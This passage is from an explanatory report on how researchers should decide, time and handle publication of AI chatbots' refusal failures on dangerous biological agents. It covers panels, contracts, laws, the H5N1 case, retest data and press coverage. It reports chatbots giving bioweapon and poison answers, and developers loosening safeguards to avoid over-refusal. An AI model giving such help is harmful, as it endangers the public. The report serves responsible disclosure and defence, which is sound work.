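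### When one objector can block publication

Requiring everyone's consent creates the opposite problem. Suppose naming C would do more good than harm, perhaps because many hospitals could prepare for it, but ten parties must all agree. If each has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, the chance that at least one blocks publication is again 65%. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse, and compare it to the veto held by each permanent member of the United Nations Security Council. If five developers share a refusal gap and each can veto the paper, its publication depends on whichever company is most worried about it.

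Their remedy is a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone, or to block others alone, until the group is no longer biased in either direction. They suggest several ways to do this.

The simplest approach is for the people involved to share their evidence and reasoning. This is difficult with an information hazard, because telling another team about C may itself do harm. Two teams could discuss their general reasons for publishing without naming any agent, but they might never learn that they had found the same gap.

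A team that cannot consult the others can still take their likely judgments into account. Its decision to publish makes a difference only if every other team has decided not to, so it should estimate the benefit as if it knew they had. In one of the paper's worked examples, a person acting alone should go ahead whenever the estimated benefit is above zero. If there are two people, each should require an estimate of at least 0.54, and if there are four, at least 1, where 1 is the typical size of an error. Few teams could calculate such a threshold for a real paper, as Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge. But a team that appears to be alone in favouring publication can treat that as evidence that it has missed something.

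People can also agree to follow a group decision even when they think it is wrong. Letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias, since height is unrelated to optimism, but it would not protect the group from that person's mistakes. A majority vote protects better against individual mistakes. If five people each have an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least three are wrong is 0.9%, compared with a 41% chance that at least one is. The vote protects equally against wrongly publishing and wrongly withholding.

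Scientists have sometimes acted together in this way. In 1974, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until participants at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on guidelines in February 1975.

If only teams that have found the gap can vote, the result leans towards publication, because teams that thought such tests too dangerous to run have no say. Bostrom and colleagues raise this concern about votes in general, and also suggest including people whom the decision will affect.

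*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply posted online, objects that history does not support the principle of conformity. Bostrom and colleagues had already conceded that it is unclear whether universal conformity would have done more good than harm. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access would presumably have opposed the leak. They answer that people may remember successful mavericks better than harmful ones, and that scientists now win prizes for being first, which leaves less natural caution to offset the curse.

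Neither side offers a count of cases, so the historical argument is unsettled. It matters less for refusal gaps, because a dissenter can reveal, without naming C, that a developer ignored a report. Ellsberg had no comparable way to make his point while withholding the dangerous part.

### What each possible decider stands to gain

Authors know the test best, but a striking paper brings them attention and perhaps their next grant. They have also decided that the subject is worth studying, so they are more likely than outsiders to favour publication.

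The developer has the opposite interest, because companies like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing, and a published failure undermines that claim. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that even when FAR.AI raises a finding, the companies listen but dispute how serious it is, set their own timetables for improving safeguards and do not guarantee that they will act.

It may also be unclear who within the company would decide. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Many policies left unclear who could make or veto a final decision, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. These scores measure written commitments, so a company's practices may be better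 than its policy. But an author who leaves the decision to a developer often cannot know whether a safety specialist or a sales executive will make it. Developers should therefore be able to comment and request a delay, but not veto publication.

A funder can set conditions before the work begins, when the authors have little to lose by accepting them. A funder that supports several teams may also notice that two of them have the same finding, which the teams could not see themselves. But a foundation that pays for biosecurity work may welcome alarming results because they justify its programme, and an AI company that funds research may prefer reassuring ones.

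University ethics boards are poorly suited to this decision. They exist mainly to protect people who take part in research, and a test that only sends questions to a model may have no participants. Under American federal rules, these boards also should not count the possible long-range effects of applying new knowledge among the risks they review. An ethics board's approval is therefore not evidence that publishing C's name is safe. A biosafety committee will know more about toxins and pathogens, but it usually reviews laboratory experiments.

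Journals can recruit specialist reviewers and insist on changes. In the early 2000s, after two studies that some people thought could help bioweapons developers, a group of journals agreed to screen papers for information that was especially open to misuse and to seek outside advice. Bostrom and colleagues think this may have helped to lift the unilateralist's curse, even though the agreement had no legal force. But alarming papers also attract readers to a journal, and rejected authors can try another journal. Much AI research appears first on preprint servers, which check papers quickly and post them before peer review. By the time a journal's reviewer objects to naming an agent, the name may have been public for months, so authors need to decide whether to include it before they post the paper.

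Government agencies can consult secret intelligence about attackers and can warn hospitals privately. But officials may be too cautious, because the public is more likely to blame them for an attack that follows a publication than for a useful paper that never appears. A government may also want to protect a national company. Deferring to national authorities doesn't remove the unilateralist's curse internationally, because the findings can reach every country once the government most favourable to publication allows it.

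Several of these parties could contribute to a small panel that makes the decision, since none of them should decide alone. It might have five voting members: a toxicologist, a biosecurity specialist, a public health official, an AI security researcher and someone with no professional stake in the subject. The authors and developers would give evidence but not vote. The authors should choose the panel before testing begins and agree to accept its majority decision. The panel should vote separately on whether to publish the agent's name, the model's name and the questions.

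If each of the ten teams in the earlier example convened its own panel, and each panel had a 0.9% chance of error, the chance that at least one wrongly allowed publication would be about 8%. That is much lower than 65%, but a single panel for all ten teams would keep the chance at 0.9%. The proposed central bodies for receiving reports would be a natural place for such a panel, because they could see that several teams had found the same gap.

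### When a contract decides

A tester who works for a developer may have signed a confidentiality agreement, before finding anything, that lets the developer decide whether findings are published. SFist, a San Francisco news site, summarises a *New York Times* report on experts who test chatbots for AI companies. One of them, the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, said that a chatbot had given him alarming answers and that the company had then added safeguards, which he considered insufficient. SFist does not name the company or say why, so readers do not know which company to question. A confidentiality agreement that stopped a tester from naming the company would have the same effect.

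Some secrecy in these contracts is reasonable. Hired testers may see unreleased models or learn how a filter works, and companies would admit fewer testers if testers could publish whatever they liked. Critics object to agreements that also hide the company's failures. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign one "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote her remark and report complaints on the forum Hacker News that people who sign up for OpenAI's biology bounty have no recourse if the company rejects their submission. Paid testers at least receive something in return, but they may avoid criticising a client if they want another contract.

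The narrower agreement that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose for bounties would also suit hired testers if it let them name the company after a fixed date and say whether they thought its response was adequate. Someone who has already signed a broader agreement can ask the company for the same terms in writing, and should get legal advice before breaking the agreement they signed.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, overrides some of these contracts. A developer of the most advanced models may not use a contract to stop certain employees from warning the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a colleague with the power to fix the problem. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act's transparency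 rules.

The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an outside consultant probably cannot rely on it. It also does not cover telling a journalist or publishing a paper.

### The H5N1 papers

The best-known attempt to redact biological research concerned two papers on H5N1 influenza, a bird flu that had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but rarely spread from person to person. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin separately produced altered viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for humans. The US National Institutes of Health had funded both teams. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

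The American government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review the papers. In December 2011, the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that could let someone repeat the work. The board could only advise, and the government passed its recommendation to the journals as a request. The editors of *Science* took the request seriously, but said their decision would depend heavily on a clear plan for giving the missing details to responsible scientists who needed them.

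No such plan existed. Laboratories monitoring bird flu in many countries wanted to know which genetic changes to look for, and someone would have had to decide which laboratories qualified, who would hold the details and what would happen if a recipient passed them on. American rules on exports and freedom of information made selective sharing even harder. In January 2012, leading flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in this kind of work, but the pause lasted about a year.

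The World Health Organization brought flu researchers, public health officials and representatives of the journals together in Geneva that February. The group preferred to delay publication and then print both papers in full, partly because nobody could quickly set up a system for sharing the redacted details. Most participants worked in flu research or public health, which may have made them more sympathetic to the scientists' case than a wider group would have been.

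Fouchier and Kawaoka revised their papers, and the advisory board reconsidered them at the end of March. It voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. Its members had received new information about the value of the work for monitoring bird flu, and the revised papers explained the risks more clearly. Fouchier's, for example, made it plainer that the ferrets infected through the air had not died. Michael Osterholm, a board member who voted against Fouchier's paper, complained that the organisers had arranged the meeting to produce the result they wanted.

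The Dutch government still required Fouchier to get an export licence before sending the revised paper to *Science*. He applied under protest and received one in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

People who favoured redaction learned that they needed a working system for sharing the missing details before asking a journal to remove them. Without one, the board had to choose between withholding the details from everyone and giving them to everyone. Opponents could point to the useful information scientists would have lost, and to the publicity. The request for redaction created its own attention hazard, because the dispute made two technical papers world news for half a year. Both sides also learned that review had come too late, because the experiments were complete and Fouchier had already described his results at a conference.

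The case is weaker evidence against redacting a paper on a refusal gap. Flu laboratories worldwide could use the missing details, whereas the agent's name and the test questions mainly concern a few developers and health agencies, whom the author can contact before publication. Authors can also now copy the arrangement with IBBIS, in which an independent committee decides who may see the withheld parts of the Microsoft-led protein study. The lesson about timing applies fully, because an author who has already named C in a talk has little left to redact.

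### What the law says about redaction

California's SB 53 sets a general rule for redacting safety documents. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks and, with each new frontier model, a report that includes a summary of their risk assessments. A developer may remove details from these documents when necessary to protect public safety, national security, its trade secrets or its own cybersecurity, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years.

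A developer that found a refusal gap for agent C could therefore leave C's name out of its report, but it should say that it removed details of a biological risk for public safety. Having to give a reason makes it harder to present the removal of a trade secret as a safety measure. But the redaction rule does not require an independent person to check the reason, and it gives readers no right to see the unredacted report.

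Many refusal gaps may not need to appear in the report. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A weapons risk counts only if the model provides expert-level assistance. The definition also excludes risks from information publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than such a model. A developer could argue that this exclusion covers most answers about lesser-known agents, since the literature on them is public. Opponents could reply that a clear explanation is not substantially similar to facts scattered across many papers.

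New York's RAISE Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has almost the same redaction rule, including the five-year period. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that the governor signed the original act in December 2025 and the amended version in March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026).

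Both laws apply to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and place most duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Neither law covers a researcher who only asks such a model questions. New York also exempts its accredited colleges and universities when they do academic research on AI models, so one that trained a very large model for research would not have to follow the redaction rule.

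Members of the public can report "critical safety incidents" to a state office in California, and will be able to do so in New York. The definitions cover harm that has already happened and some cases in which a model deceives its developer, so a model's failure to refuse a dangerous request would not normally qualify if it has not yet hurt anyone.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code that developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The chapter covers only general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", and its chairs assumed when drafting it that it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. Signatories publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may leave out details that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.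 The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, generally receives the full versions in confidence.

This gives the European regulator a routine way to compare a redacted summary with the original, which California's redaction rule does not provide. The public gets less information than in California, because the code does not require each redaction to be described and justified. The code does not bind independent researchers either.

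Outside researchers do not have to follow these rules, but California's is easy to adopt. Researchers who already describe and justify each redaction would only need to keep the unredacted version for five years. Publishing a commitment with the paper would go further than the law requires.

### Dual-use research rules and export controls

American rules on dual-use research are mainly conditions on federal funding for the life sciences. The government's 2024 policy covers certain experiments with pathogens and toxins. It only encourages institutions to oversee computer models that could directly enable the design of dangerous agents, and it does not require review of tests of a chatbot's refusals. An executive order of May 2025 called for the policy to be revised or replaced, so a tester with federal funding should ask their institution which version applies. The applicable rules could change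 if the tester starts checking the chatbot's answers in a laboratory.

Export controls, which Fouchier faced, are more likely to affect an independent researcher. They can cover technical information needed to produce certain agents but generally exempt information that is already public. A table of agents and refusal rates probably falls outside them. A file of detailed answers that a specialist has checked and corrected might be covered, and emailing it to a developer or reviewer in another country could count as an export. The author should get legal advice before sending such a file abroad, or send only the questions and let the developer generate the answers.

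## When to publish, and what to do afterwards

The agent's name stays hazardous even after developers fix their models, so rules about when to publish mainly concern the general finding and the names of the affected developers.

### Four ways to set the date

An author can publish on a fixed date, when a retest confirms the repair, when most affected developers have made repairs, or in stages. In a hypothetical case, five developers' models have the same gap in their refusals, and all five developers receive the report on the same day. Retests confirm repairs by four of them after 12, 20, 38 and 70 days, and the fifth never replies.

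| Rule | Result in the example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed date, day 45 | The paper appears with three gaps closed and two open | Attackers may use the open gaps |
| Every repair confirmed | The paper never appears | One silent developer can block it |
| Most developers have made repairs | The paper appears on day 38 if "most" means three, or day 70 if it means four | An attacker can still use the remaining models |
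| In stages | The general finding appears on day 45 and the repair dates on day 90 | Readers may combine clues from the two publications |

A fixed publication date lets everyone plan, and no developer can postpone it by working slowly. Waiting for a confirmed repair protects the public better when only one developer is involved, but it gives a company that fears bad publicity a reason to delay. Publishing when a retest confirms the repair, or on a final date if that comes first, solves most of this problem.

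The number of repaired models is a poor measure of safety, because an attacker needs only one model that answers. If every BioTIER model except the least cautious had been repaired, that one would still have answered nearly all the dangerous prompts. Marshall and colleagues argue that attackers will benefit from trying more models until all the leading ones reliably refuse. A majority threshold can still be a fair way to stop one slow company from delaying everyone else, but meeting it doesn't mean the danger has mostly passed.

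Publishing in stages gets the general finding out early, but an announcement can prompt attackers to look for the gap while it is still open. This risk matters less when most models share the gap, as with BioTIER's anonymised theme, because almost any model an attacker tried would have it.

### Matching the rule to the model

For a gap in one hosted model, the best rule is to wait until retests confirm that the developer has fixed it, but to set a final date for the wait. The author should retest again two or three weeks after the first successful retest, in case the fix was temporary. If the final date passes without a fix, the author can publish the general finding, but should leave out the developer's name if its model is one of the few highly capable ones with the gap.

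When many developers share a gap, it works better to publish in two stages, with the first on a fixed date common to all of them. The first publication gives the general finding and the number of developers who have made repairs. The second gives each developer's record. If readers know which five developers were tested, and only the four that have made repairs are named, they can identify the fifth by elimination. While only one or two gaps remain open in highly capable models, the author should therefore give the count without names.

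For an open-weight model, the author should choose the publication date based on when the developer will release its next version and how long hosting companies need to add filters to the old one. The author should then publish the general finding, which matters to anyone choosing a model to build on, but keep the agent's name confidential.

Open-weight models are another reason to doubt that an agent's name becomes safe to publish after a set period. SecureBio estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months. If that lag stays the same, a year after a closed model appears, comparable open-weight models will have been available for about eight months. They also refuse less often, so after a year's delay an attacker may have more capable help than when the tester found the refusal failure.

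### BioTIER's repeat runs

A fix can also fail after publication. On 2 July 2026, weeks after the first runs, Marshall and colleagues repeated their test on four leading models with the same prompts and grading. The table shows the share of the 398 dangerous prompts that each model refused.

| Model | First run | July run | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% | +28 |
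| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% | −15 |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% | −12 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% | 0 |

The three large changes are unlikely to be due to chance. Each prompt was run ten times, but even if each counted only once, the standard error of the difference for Grok would be about 3 points, so its fall is roughly four standard errors.

The cause of Gemini's improvement is fairly clear. SecureBio attributes it to new blocks by Google's API filter, which accounted for none of Gemini's refusals in the first run and almost all of them in July. The causes of the other two models' falls are less clear. Their developers may have loosened the safeguards to avoid refusing harmless questions, but the share of BioTIER's harmless prompts that each of the four models answered changed by no more than about 2 points. The models already answered nearly all of those prompts, however, so the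 test had little room to detect such a benefit.

The changes were spread across many themes and mostly went in the same direction within each model. This suggests that a developer that loosens a filter for biology in general could accidentally undo a repair for agent C. The repeat runs measured overall refusal and did not follow a reported gap, so they don't include a case of this. Still, they make it unsafe to assume that a model that refused in May will refuse in July.

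If the author has published C's name after a successful repair, anyone who remembers it can use the model again as soon as the repair lapses. Suppose, for illustration, that a repair has a 3% chance of lapsing each month. The chance that it lapses within two years is 1 − 0.97^24, or about 52%. If five developers have made independent repairs, the chance that at least one lapses in that time is about 97%. A single successful retest is therefore a reasonable condition for publishing the history of a gap, but not the name.

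### What a public tracker reveals

SecureBio has set up a public tracker of refusal rates and plans to update it regularly as new models appear. The tracker shows how often each model refuses dangerous prompts and how often it answers harmless ones, so a model that refuses everything won't get a good overall result.

The tracker makes it harder for developers to ignore a poor result, because rivals and customers can see it. It can also alert developers to unnoticed changes in their own safeguards. This works only if someone retests existing models as well as new ones, because a model can change without a new version number, as GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 did.

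Buyers can use the tracker to compare models, but they need to know the date of each score. A company that chose GPT-5.5 because of the model's first score would have overestimated its July refusal rate by 15 points. Buyers also need to check that the score applies to the service they will use.

The tracker shows attackers which models answer most freely, but this helps them little because permissive models are already easy to find. It also shows which models have recently become more permissive, and a sudden drop in refusals by a highly capable model is more useful to them. The tester could tell the developer about such a drop first and wait perhaps a week before updating the public score.

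The tracker's overall score can't show whether a fix for one agent has stopped working. If agent C appeared in a hypothetical 4 of the 398 prompts and a model went from refusing all four to answering all four, its score would fall by only 1 point. The change would be easier to see in scores for narrow themes, but publishing those scores could reveal the gap, so the tester should keep checking C privately and publish only broad results.

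### How the press handled two reports

Journalists also have to weigh detail against safety. The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) begins with a chatbot test that the microbiologist David Relman carried out for an AI company. Relman asked the newspaper to withhold the pathogen's name and other specifics because he feared inspiring an attack. He withheld the company's name because of a confidentiality agreement.

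The first omission protects the public, and readers can understand Relman's warning without the pathogen's name. The second mainly protects the company from questions.

The article disclosed more about other conversations, naming the chatbots and describing some of the threats in them. Kevin Esvelt, who supplied several of the transcripts, withheld others he considered too dangerous to share. He and other scientists worried that news coverage could guide attackers but hoped public scrutiny would push companies to improve their products.

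The Times showed the transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity, so readers did not have to rely only on the people who had obtained them. Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins called some of the proposed strategies "remarkably creative and realistic". Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai, doubted that an amateur could make a virus, but worried about experienced people using AI.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google replied that the conversations did not contain enough detail to let someone cause harm. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, said plausible-sounding text was different from what a person would need to act, and that the company accepted some unnecessary refusals as a precaution. OpenAI said one of the examples did not meaningfully increase anyone's ability to cause harm. Google said its newest models would no longer answer the "more serious" questions, and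 that its biologists had judged the information in other answers, from an earlier model, to be public and harmless. The Times also disclosed that it was suing OpenAI over copyright, which helps readers judge the newspaper's independence.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate rose in the months after the article appeared. Publicity may have encouraged Google to fix the model, but SecureBio doesn't connect the two events, and Google may already have planned the change.

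According to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026), the *Wall Street Journal* published an investigation on 25 July 2026. It concerned ordinary users, not hired testers. In *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, Pearl (2026) writes that the *Journal* reported that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons, and that specialists later judged some of the exchanges dangerously accurate. OpenAI banned the users but did not notify the authorities.

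The Journal named OpenAI and examined its decisions. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* adds that OpenAI internally rated GPT-5 as high-risk in summer 2025 and lowered the rating that autumn. Executives reportedly told staff that the models should not refuse too often, to avoid blocking health researchers. These details let the public question OpenAI's conduct without revealing which agent an attacker should ask about.

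OpenAI told the Journal that most of the requests concerned poisons. It also said it designs its models to refuse harmful requests, tests them before release, and can detect and disrupt attempts to get dangerous biological information. OpenAI contacts law enforcement when it finds an imminent and credible risk of harm, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries*. The article also says people had sent similar requests to Claude, Gemini and Grok, so naming only OpenAI could mislead readers about how widespread the problem was.

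Pearl conveyed all the main claims without naming an agent. Some other coverage was more specific, though readers didn't need those specifics to consider whether OpenAI should have called the police. Pearl also quoted the Journal's statement that experts found "some" exchanges accurate, while CybersecAsia dropped that qualification and introduced the answers in general as detailed and workable. An author can't control such changes, but can make them less likely by putting the qualification in the same sentence as the striking claim.

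The Journal's investigation also suggests that people ask chatbots about these subjects without a research paper to prompt them. This supports the possibility of independent discovery but provides little evidence about lesser-known agents, because we can't tell from a count of requests about poisons whether users would have thought of agent C.

### Answering questions after release

Before publication, the team should write down what its members may say and choose one person to answer questions. SecureBio publishes the principles it follows in its model assessments, and a smaller team could publish a page explaining how it will handle withheld material.

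Readers and journalists will try to guess the agent. If the author denies the wrong guesses but declines to comment on the right one, the refusal confirms it. The author therefore has to answer every guess the same way: "We do not confirm or rule out any agent." Questions about the agent's properties are just as risky, because seven yes-or-no answers can distinguish up to 128 possibilities, enough to identify one agent from a list of 70.

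The author can still explain the method, the uncertainty, when they reported the findings to developers and what the retests found. Journalists don't need the withheld name for background. The Times evidently honored Relman's request, but an agreement with one reporter doesn't bind everyone who later sees that reporter's notes.

Requests for data should go to the outside body that holds the file, if there is one. Applicants should explain what they want to check, because the holder may be able to answer without releasing the agents' names. For example, if they want to know whether one agent accounts for most of the gap, the holder can recalculate the result without it and send the new total. The team should set a deadline for replies, perhaps two weeks, and publish the number of requests accepted and rejected each year, so that outsiders can notice if the holder rejects nearly everyone.

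### Handling a leak

A stranger's correct guess on a forum calls for a different response from a stolen results table. The guess is one of many until the team confirms it, so the team should usually say nothing. If someone has posted the table or other authentic material, the team should act the same day:

1. Save a secure record of what leaked, without forwarding it to the whole team.
2. Privately ask the site to remove the material.
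3. Tell the affected developers and the body that holds the original file.
4. Ask the developers to check that their repairs still work.
5. Warn health agencies or DNA synthesis companies if they can use the information.

A public demand for removal may attract more readers than the leak did. If journalists ask, the team can say that it is investigating a possible disclosure and will not discuss the contents. A partial leak doesn't justify publishing the rest of the data. If a name leaks, for example, the questions and answers are still private.

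The team also needs to find out how the leak happened. If the source was an old slide or a public code repository, other copies may contain the same information.

### Correcting mistakes

An author should correct a withheld result as openly as any other. Suppose specialists later decide that the lesser-known agent with 1 refusal in 10 in the earlier invented example is harmless in practice. Removing it leaves the lesser-known group with 30 refusals out of 40, or 75%, and reduces the gap from 30 points to 17. The correction should give both figures and explain the reason without naming the agent.

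The date of a correction can help readers identify a coded agent. If a government removes one toxin from its list on Monday and the author removes one coded agent on Tuesday, readers may infer that they are the same. The author can avoid this by including the correction in a scheduled update, provided that the delay doesn't leave readers with a seriously misleading result. The author should keep the original file and publish a second commitment for the corrected one, so that a checker can compare both.

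Summaries need correcting too. SecureBio reports one of the July falls for GPT-5.5 Pro, but Marshall and colleagues list GPT-5.5 as the model they retested. This small difference could lead a buyer to the wrong conclusion about either model.

### Retesting on a schedule

A sensible schedule would test the repair again after a few weeks, then every three months, and whenever the developer releases a new version. Asking five questions five times each would take only 25 requests. If lapses occur at random times, testing every three months leaves them undiscovered for an average of about six and a half weeks. Monthly tests reduce that to about two weeks and may be worth the extra work for a highly capable model.

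The retest should cover every version that the developer still offers. In BioTIER, one small model refused 41.1% of the dangerous prompts, while several larger models in the same family refused more than 90%. The New York Times found that after one developer changed its filters to block a particular threat, an older version that was still available discussed it in detail. The developer replied that it deliberately kept offering older models because they were less likely to provide harmful information. Even if that is generally true, the developer should still check the older model for the same gap.

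The author should report a lapse to the developer urgently and in private. The developer already knows the agent and has repaired the gap before, so the deadline can be shorter than the first one, perhaps 14 days. The author can publish the lapse after the developer has fixed it. Retesting can stop when the developer withdraws the model or shows an outside body that it runs equivalent tests itself.

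### Deciding whether to open the names

The paper should state what could lead to the release of the withheld names, so that the team doesn't have to invent a rule under pressure. For a lesser-known agent, a team might adopt these rules:

| Later event | Decision |
|---|---|
| Developers repair the gap | Keep the name closed, because a repair can lapse and other models may have the same gap |
| Several years pass | Review the decision, but don't release the name automatically |
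| Someone guesses the name | Neither confirm nor deny it |
| A reliable source makes the name and the finding widely known | Consider confirming it if that would help defenders |
| Doctors gain an effective and widely available treatment | Consider release if the remaining harm would be small |
| Defenders beyond the reach of private warnings need the name | Consider release if they could act on it |
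| Independent specialists find that the agent is not dangerous | Consider release if it would not expose the other agents |

The independent panel that made the original decision should also make these, by the same majority vote. It can review the names once a year and whenever one of the listed events occurs. The panel can release a withheld name at the next review but can't undo publication, so it should release a name only when it can identify who would benefit and how.

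The team should also plan for its members moving to other jobs. The outside body will then need the file, the salt for the commitment and written authority to call the panel together. The rules should set a date for destroying the file if nobody still needs it. Once the file is destroyed, nobody will be able to open the commitment, so the holder should first ask the developers and any current checkers whether they still need the evidence.
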